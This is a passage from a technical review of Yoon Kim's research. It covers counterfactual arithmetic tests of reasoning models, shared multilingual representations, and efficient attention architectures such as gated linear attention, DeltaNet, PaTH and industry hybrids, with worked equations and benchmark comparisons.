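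Wu and colleagues argue that a learner with "the right inductive biases" would form a general concept of addition and apply it in any base. This is their answer to the objection that the result could also be called trivial, since any learner does better on what it has seen more often. Kim's thesis used inductive bias as a reason to build structure into a model, while this study uses it as a standard for judging models that have no such structure. The study leaves open how to meet that standard.

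### Later tests on reasoning models

The GPT-4 scores come from a March 2023 model, which predates reasoning models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models can write out every carry, so the 38.6% score probably doesn't reflect how well strong models do two-digit sums today. Later studies have used related tests, but not the whole suite of 11 tasks.

In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) tested small reasoning models trained on the outputs of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They gave the models questions such as 6 + 3 in base 7, which is 12. The models mostly worked straight through the problems without checking their work. When the researchers made them begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to set off a longer answer with checking and backtracking, performance improved by up to 60%. The models therefore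 had a better method but often didn't use it. The 16 examples had a similar effect on GPT-4.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, tested eight open reasoning models on arithmetic with numbers of one to ten digits, with 32 attempts at each problem. Every model solved every base-10 addition problem at least once. In base-7 multiplication, the hardest of the four conditions, the models failed to solve 40% of the problems on average, partly because many of the problems are long. A first attempt could also understate a model's ability. The smallest model solved 8% of three-digit additions in base 7 on the first try and 98% within 32 tries.

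The gap also appears when the facts change and the rules stay the same. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) compares answers to the same questions before and after a change to the facts in a database. GPT-5.4-Mini did equally well both times when it only had to look up a value. On the questions that needed the longest reasoning, its accuracy fell from 77.0% to 58.1%. Difficulty is a weaker explanation here, because the wording and the steps are identical. The model was apparently still relying on facts from its training that conflicted with the table it was given.

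Together, these results suggest that the problem Wu and colleagues found still existed in 2026, at least in small and open models. They do not show how large the problem is in the strongest models.

### Formal languages and shared representations

In the counterfactual tasks, researchers know the rule but not what the model learned about it in training. Akyürek, Wang, Kim and colleagues avoided much of this uncertainty in *In-Context Language Learning* (2024) by inventing new languages. They generated random finite automata, simple machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols and accept only certain strings. One might accept only strings in which every *a* is followed by a *b*. The model sees some accepted strings in its prompt and has to produce more.

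Transformers did this better than the other architectures, including LSTMs. Models that update their memory the same way at every step, regardless of the input, did worst. This was a useful warning for anyone looking for a more efficient replacement for attention, as Kim's group was. Using strings generated by known rules also gives researchers some of the direct access to structure that Kim had wanted in his thesis. They can check every answer against the rules, but they still have to find out how the network represents them.

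*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024), which Kim co-authored and which appeared at ICLR in 2025, proposes that a language model maps different kinds of input into one shared space, where inputs with similar meanings are close together. The name comes from a neuroscience theory that a central hub in the brain combines information from regions specialized for particular senses. The researchers found that sentences with the same meaning in different languages have similar representations in the model's middle layers. They examined these layers with the logit lens, a method that converts a network's intermediate state into the words it would predict from there. The words tended to be in the language that dominated the training data, usually English. Models that take in images or audio behaved similarly.

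The researchers could also intervene in English while the model was processing another language, and steer its output in the expected direction. This comes closer to what Kim had wanted, since they could read the representation and use it to change what the model did. But they had to find that representation after training, much as others had to search for trees inside BERT. A shared space of meanings is much less structured than a parse tree, and interventions aren't guaranteed to work every time.

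### Kim's views in 2023

Kim discussed the potential and risks of language models on a podcast from MIT CSAIL Alliances, the industry program of MIT's computer science laboratory. The episode is undated but probably from 2023, because ChatGPT plugins were current and OpenAI had announced but not yet released GPT-4's ability to interpret images.

One of his questions was whether predicting the next word is enough to produce intelligence, and his answer was "Maybe, maybe not". He offered a philosophical argument that it might be. Someone who could perfectly predict the next state of every particle in the world would in a sense have solved physics, and perfectly predicting what a person will say next would likewise require a great deal of knowledge. He was still surprised that next-word prediction seemed to work in practice.

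He was more definite about risk, calling scenarios in which a superintelligence keeps improving itself and decides that humanity is not helpful "very, very far fetched" and a distraction from real dangers. He also did not see the comparison with nuclear war, though he said that people should "remain humble" about the risks. He gave little argument for finding these scenarios implausible, so the interview is weak evidence that they are. His own concern was that language models could help malicious people build bombs or break into computer systems. He said this in 2023, before reasoning models, and may have changed his mind since.

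Kim was also "certainly worried" that the technology would concentrate power, although he thought the same of search engines and smartphones and did not want to treat language models as a special case. He expected the benefits to outweigh the risks overall, and mentioned legal advice for people who cannot afford a lawyer. If the benefits do outweigh the risks, as many people as possible should have access, which requires models that are cheaper to train and run. This was one of his reasons for working on efficiency. It also led to his other research question, whether transformers are enough or whether another architecture could perform as well at a lower cost.

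## Efficient architectures: linear attention, the delta rule and state tracking

In 2017, Kim made attention more complex by extending it to whole parse trees. By 2023, his group was working on a simpler form of attention that needs less computation.

### Why attention is expensive

A transformer computes three vectors for each token, called a key, a value and a query. At token $t$, attention compares the query with the key of every token so far and averages the values accordingly:

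$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}\, v_i.$$

The first token needs one comparison and the thousandth needs 1,000. A text of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 500,500 comparisons and one of 2,000 tokens takes about 2 million, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the work. The transformer must also keep every key and value in memory while it generates text, because any later query may use them.

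In a talk at Cambridge, *Linear Transformers for Efficient Sequence Modeling*, Kim (2025) presented his group's alternatives. In undated slides with the same title, he gives two examples of sequences that are hard for transformers, the *Harry Potter* series, at a million words, and human DNA, at 3.2 billion nucleotides. At one token per word, the novels would require about 500 billion comparisons each time the network applied attention, which it does many times.

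### A memory of fixed size

Linear attention, which Katharopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, removes the exponential. The simplest version also drops the division, and the terms can then be regrouped:

$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The matrix $S_t$ is a memory. Each new token adds its value to the memory under its key, and multiplying the matrix by a query reads from it. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S_t$ has 16,384 numbers however long the text is, as many as the keys and values of 64 tokens. Softmax attention can't use this shortcut, because it applies the exponential to each query-key comparison separately and so needs the individual keys.

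Linear attention is a recurrent network whose state is a matrix, so it generates text efficiently but is awkward to train. GPUs are fast when they can do many operations at once, and they have special circuits for multiplying large matrices. Updating the state one token at a time leaves most of that capacity idle, and writing out a new matrix at every step wastes time on moving data. Comparing all pairs of tokens in one large multiplication avoids this, but makes the work quadratic in sequence length again.

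The usual compromise, which predates Kim's work, is to split the text into chunks of 64 or 128 tokens. Let the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ be the queries, keys and values in one chunk, and let $S$ be the memory at its start. The outputs and the next memory are

$$O = QS^\top + (QK^\top \odot M)V, \qquad S_{\text{next}} = S + V^\top K,$$

where $M$ is a table of ones and zeros that blocks each token from seeing later ones. The first term in $O$ is what the tokens read from earlier chunks, and the second compares tokens within the chunk. For a text of 4,096 tokens and chunks of 64, there are 64 steps in sequence instead of 4,096, and about 133,000 comparisons instead of 8.4 million. Almost all the work is matrix multiplication.

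Even so, linear attention was slower in practice than well-optimized softmax attention. Kim's group wrote FlashLinearAttention, an implementation that moves less data in and out of GPU memory, much as FlashInside did for grammars.

The other problem was accuracy. RetNet, a linear model whose memory fades at a fixed rate, had a perplexity of 18.6, compared with 16.9 for a transformer. *Gated Linear Attention Transformers with Hardware-Efficient Training* (2023), which Kim's group presented at ICML in 2024, makes the fading depend on the text:

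$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t) + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The network uses the current token to compute $\alpha_t$, a list of numbers between 0 and 1, and multiplies each column of the memory by one of them. This gate lets the network learn, for example, to clear the memory when the topic changes. It also addresses the weakness that Akyürek and colleagues found in models that update their memory the same way for every input. The chunked algorithm still works with the gate.

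### The delta rule

A gate can fade old material, but it is poorly suited to correcting a single item. Suppose a model stores the value (3, 1) under the key (1, 0) and later receives a new value, (5, 2), for the same key. Plain linear attention adds the two values, so a query for that key returns (8, 3) instead of (5, 2).

DeltaNet first looks up what the memory holds for the key, and then writes only the difference:

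$$S_t = S_{t-1} + b_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

If the first write was at full strength, the lookup returns (3, 1), so the difference is (2, 1). After the update, the memory returns (5, 2) if $b_t = 1$, or (4, 1.5) if $b_t = 0.5$, which is halfway between the old and new values. The network computes $b_t$ from the current token, so it can learn when to overwrite. Anything stored under a perpendicular key, such as (0, 1), doesn't change.

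A forget gate could also have cleared the old value here, but only because the key (1, 0) lines up with one column of the memory. If two items are stored under the keys $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, each is spread over both columns, and no gate setting can erase one without the other. The delta rule can erase just one because it works along the direction of that item's key.

The delta rule goes back to Widrow and Hoff in 1960, and Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber built it into a linear transformer in 2021. Their training algorithm had to process text one token at a time, which made large versions inefficient to train. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Kim as last author, solved this problem by parallelizing training across the sequence.

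They started by rewriting the update as

$$S_t = S_{t-1}(I - b_t k_t k_t^\top) + b_t v_t k_t^\top.$$

The matrix in brackets is a generalized Householder matrix, which changes a vector only along one direction. The memory after many steps depends on long products of such matrices. Computing each product in full would be expensive, but a method from 1985 can store a product of $r$ of them as $r$ pairs of vectors. Yang and colleagues used it to show that DeltaNet is ordinary linear attention with corrected values $u_t$ in place of $v_t$:

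$$u_t = b_t\Big(v_t - \sum_{i<t} u_i\,(k_i^\top k_t)\Big), \qquad S_t = \sum_{i\le t} u_i k_i^\top.$$

In the example with $b_t = 1$, the corrected values are (3, 1) and (2, 1), which add up to (5, 2). Each corrected value depends on the ones before it, but those within a chunk form a small system of equations that a GPU can solve mostly with matrix multiplications. The rest of the computation uses the chunked algorithm for linear attention. MIT CSAIL's *Transforming transformers* reports a speedup of more than 30 times over the 2021 version in some cases.

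### What the memory loses

Kim's slides compare 1.3-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The retrieval score is the average accuracy on three tests that require finding facts in a given text. Mamba is a related recurrent model from outside Kim's group.

| Model | Perplexity | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 16.9 | 41.8 |
| RetNet | 18.6 | 30.6 |
| Mamba | 17.1 | 27.6 |
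| Gated linear attention | 17.2 | 37.7 |
| DeltaNet | 16.9 | 34.7 |
| DeltaNet with attention to nearby tokens in every other layer | 16.6 | 40.0 |
| DeltaNet with global attention in two layers | 16.6 | 47.9 |

DeltaNet matched the transformer's perplexity but scored seven points lower on retrieval. It also scored lower on retrieval than gated linear attention, which is surprising for a model meant to improve recall. This is probably because DeltaNet's memory was half as large as gated linear attention's, a limit set by its training algorithm, which makes large memories harder to use. In smaller models with equal memory, DeltaNet scored higher, averaging 22.7 against 18.7.

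A fixed-size memory makes retrieval harder in two ways. If each key has 128 numbers, at most 128 keys can be perpendicular to one another, so in a long text some items have to interfere. The network also has to select what to keep before the question arrives. In one of Kim's examples, the model must process a long regulatory document on a medical test and later copy out the type of test. A transformer still has the whole document available when the question arrives.

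Hybrids keep attention in a few layers to recover the retrieval performance that DeltaNet lost. Only those layers do quadratic work and store all their keys and values. The hybrid with two global layers beat the transformer on retrieval, but most of its lead came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test on which the transformer was the worst model in the table. On the other two tests, which involve extracting facts from web pages and documents, it led by 4.4 and 2.4 points. The hybrid clearly made up DeltaNet's loss, but the evidence that it retrieves better than full attention is weaker.

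More training did not remove the need for attention either. A pure DeltaNet with 3 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, averaged 59.8 on six standard tests, compared with 62.3 for a transformer trained the same way. Kim wrote at the end of his slides that "some type of attention-like retrieval mechanism is likely necessary". He also thought language was probably not where models whose compute grows less than quadratically with input length would matter most.

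Log-linear attention, which Guo, Yang, Kim and others proposed in 2025, is a compromise between a fixed-size memory and one that grows with every token. It keeps several memory matrices instead of one. Some cover short stretches of recent text, and others cover longer stretches of older text. Doubling the text's length adds about one matrix, so a text of a million tokens needs about 20. Computation grows only slightly faster than the length, but the model still compresses older text.

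Other researchers have kept the memory's size fixed and refined how the model uses it. Yang and researchers at NVIDIA combined the forget gate with the delta rule in Gated DeltaNet, because DeltaNet alone did poorly on texts longer than those it was trained on. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026), also from NVIDIA, lets the model control separately how much it erases and how much it writes, whereas $b_t$ sets both in the earlier models. In *Switching Linear Attention*, Lee, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) split the memory into parts and select among them according to the input. They report that this narrows the gap to softmax attention and closes it in several settings.

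### State tracking and PaTH

By April 2025, Kim was concerned with which problems an architecture can solve as well as how efficient it is. In the abstract of *Efficient and Expressive Architectures for Language Modeling*, Kim (2025) writes that transformers have theoretical limits on the problems they can solve, and gives state tracking as an example. State tracking means following how something changes over a sequence of steps, such as which cup hides a ball after several swaps, or what value a variable has after several lines of code.

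Part of the difficulty is how transformers represent order. Attention on its own ignores it, so most large language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates keys and queries by an angle that depends on the distance between two tokens. The rotation is the same whatever the words in between. *PaTH Attention* (2025), by Yang, Kim and others, replaces it with a product of matrices, one for each token on the way from the earlier position $j$ to the current one $i$. The weight of the earlier token is proportional to

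$$\exp\Big(k_j^\top \Big(\prod_{s=j+1}^{i} H_s\Big) q_i\Big), \qquad H_s = I - \beta_s w_s w_s^\top,$$

where the network computes the direction $w_s$ and the number $\beta_s$ from the tokens. These are the same kind of matrices as in DeltaNet. To see why they help, take $\beta = 2$ and $w = (1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$:

$$I - 2ww^\top = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}1 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

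This matrix turns $(a, b)$ into $(b, a)$, so it swaps two items. With three cups and the ball under the first, the state is (1, 0, 0). Swapping cups one and two and then cups two and three gives (0, 0, 1), but doing the swaps in the opposite order gives (0, 1, 0). A product of matrices can represent this because it also depends on the order.

In the actual model, $\beta_s$ stays below 2, so the matrix can only approximate a swap. At 1.9, it moves 95% of each item and leaves 5% behind. The original DeltaNet could not get this close because its $b_t$ stays below 1. At 1, the matrix would replace both items with their average, losing the information about which was which.

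The main theorem is that a PaTH transformer with one layer and two attention heads can solve a problem that is complete for the complexity class NC¹, if its numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the input length. Ordinary transformers with a fixed number of layers are limited to the class TC⁰, so they cannot solve this problem at every length if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, as the paper assumes. The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

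Training did find them on some small tasks. In one, the model reads a stream of instructions to write, ignore or recall a bit, and must output the last bit written. A one-layer transformer with RoPE made errors 6.9% of the time, and 40.3% when nearly all the instructions were "ignore". PaTH made almost none in either case. On sequences of permutations, PaTH needed fewer layers than the alternatives to reach 90% accuracy.

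The gains on ordinary text were smaller. With 760 million parameters, PaTH had a perplexity of 18.03, compared with 19.01 for RoPE. Adding a forget gate lowered PaTH's perplexity to 17.35. On a test of looking up entries in a long phone book, the gated version scored 93.8% at 4,000 tokens, compared with 20.8% for PaTH alone and 15.6% for RoPE. Converting a finished model, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to PaTH was less successful. The converted model did better on some benchmarks and worse on others, and its score on competition mathematics fell from 69.1 to 65.4.

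A later comparison, *Tasklets*, is much less favorable to PaTH. Zuhri, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained 24 kinds of small model on the same 16 tasks. On state tracking, the attention models, including PaTH, and the linear recurrent models all scored near zero, while LSTMs and other older nonlinear networks did substantially better. The test was strict, since a model had to get all 128 steps of a sequence right. One of the two state-tracking tasks also suits PaTH badly, because every step is an even permutation. Unless it changes nothing, such a permutation takes at least two swaps, and a single PaTH matrix can make only one. But the LSTMs faced the same tasks and the same scoring. PaTH's theoretical advantage is real, but it is not yet clear how often models can learn to use it.

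PaTH also does not reduce the quadratic cost of attention, and it runs somewhat slower than RoPE. Like DeltaNet, it has a built-in way of updating information that favors certain patterns. This is an inductive bias, though a far less specific one than a grammar. In MIT News' *A new way to increase the capabilities of large language models*, Kim described the general aim as finding "new primitives that maintain or improve the expressivity, while also being scalable". He also hoped to see such position encodings tried on proteins and DNA.

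### Adoption and the MiniMax objection

In October 2025 it looked as though industry might give up on linear attention. The Chinese company MiniMax had used a linear-attention hybrid in its M1 model but returned to full attention for the 230-billion-parameter M2. MiniMax (2025) explained that in a real industrial system "efficient attention still has some way to go".

Scholak (2025), who was building hybrids at the time and so had a stake, went through the reasons in *Trouble in LA LA Land*. MiniMax's hybrid did well on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it fell behind on problems that require connecting several facts across a long text. The software for running linear models was also immature. The weakness on long-text problems is a serious objection because the usual tests can miss it. It is weaker evidence against the delta rule, because MiniMax used Lightning Attention, a linear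 method that doesn't include that rule.

Within days, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published *Kimi Linear*, a hybrid whose linear layers extend Gated DeltaNet by letting each part of the memory fade at its own rate. It has three such layers for every layer of full attention, which cuts the stored keys and values by 75%. According to its abstract, it is the first such hybrid to outperform full attention "under fair comparisons". The model had 48 billion parameters, far fewer than M2, so Scholak was unsure whether the result would hold at M2's size. In July 2026, *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* announced a model with 2.8 trillion parameters and the same kind of linear layer. This shows that very large models can be built this way, but not how K3 would have performed with full attention throughout.

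Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) published a more direct comparison in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, training three models of 25 billion parameters on the same amount of text. The one with full attention averaged 49.87 on nine benchmarks. A hybrid with three Gated DeltaNet layers for each full-attention layer averaged 53.81 and did better on every benchmark except a coding test. A hybrid that used attention to nearby tokens in place of Gated DeltaNet averaged 51.15, so the gain did not come just from having less full attention. But these are mostly the kind of standard benchmarks on which MiniMax's hybrid had also looked good, so they do not settle whether a hybrid is worse at connecting facts across a long text.

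The Qwen team kept some full-attention layers for the same reason Kim gave, which is that a fixed-size memory cannot easily reproduce exact retrieval. Late in training, the team replaced those layers with sparse attention, which keeps all earlier tokens available but reads only the blocks that seem most relevant. At a million tokens, the sparse attention step ran 7.6 times as fast as full attention when reading a prompt and 4.9 times as fast when generating text.

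MiniMax has since moved away from full attention too. In May 2026 it previewed sparse attention for its M3 model rather than returning to linear attention. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) reports an advertised speedup at a million tokens of 9.7 times for reading and 15.6 times for generating.
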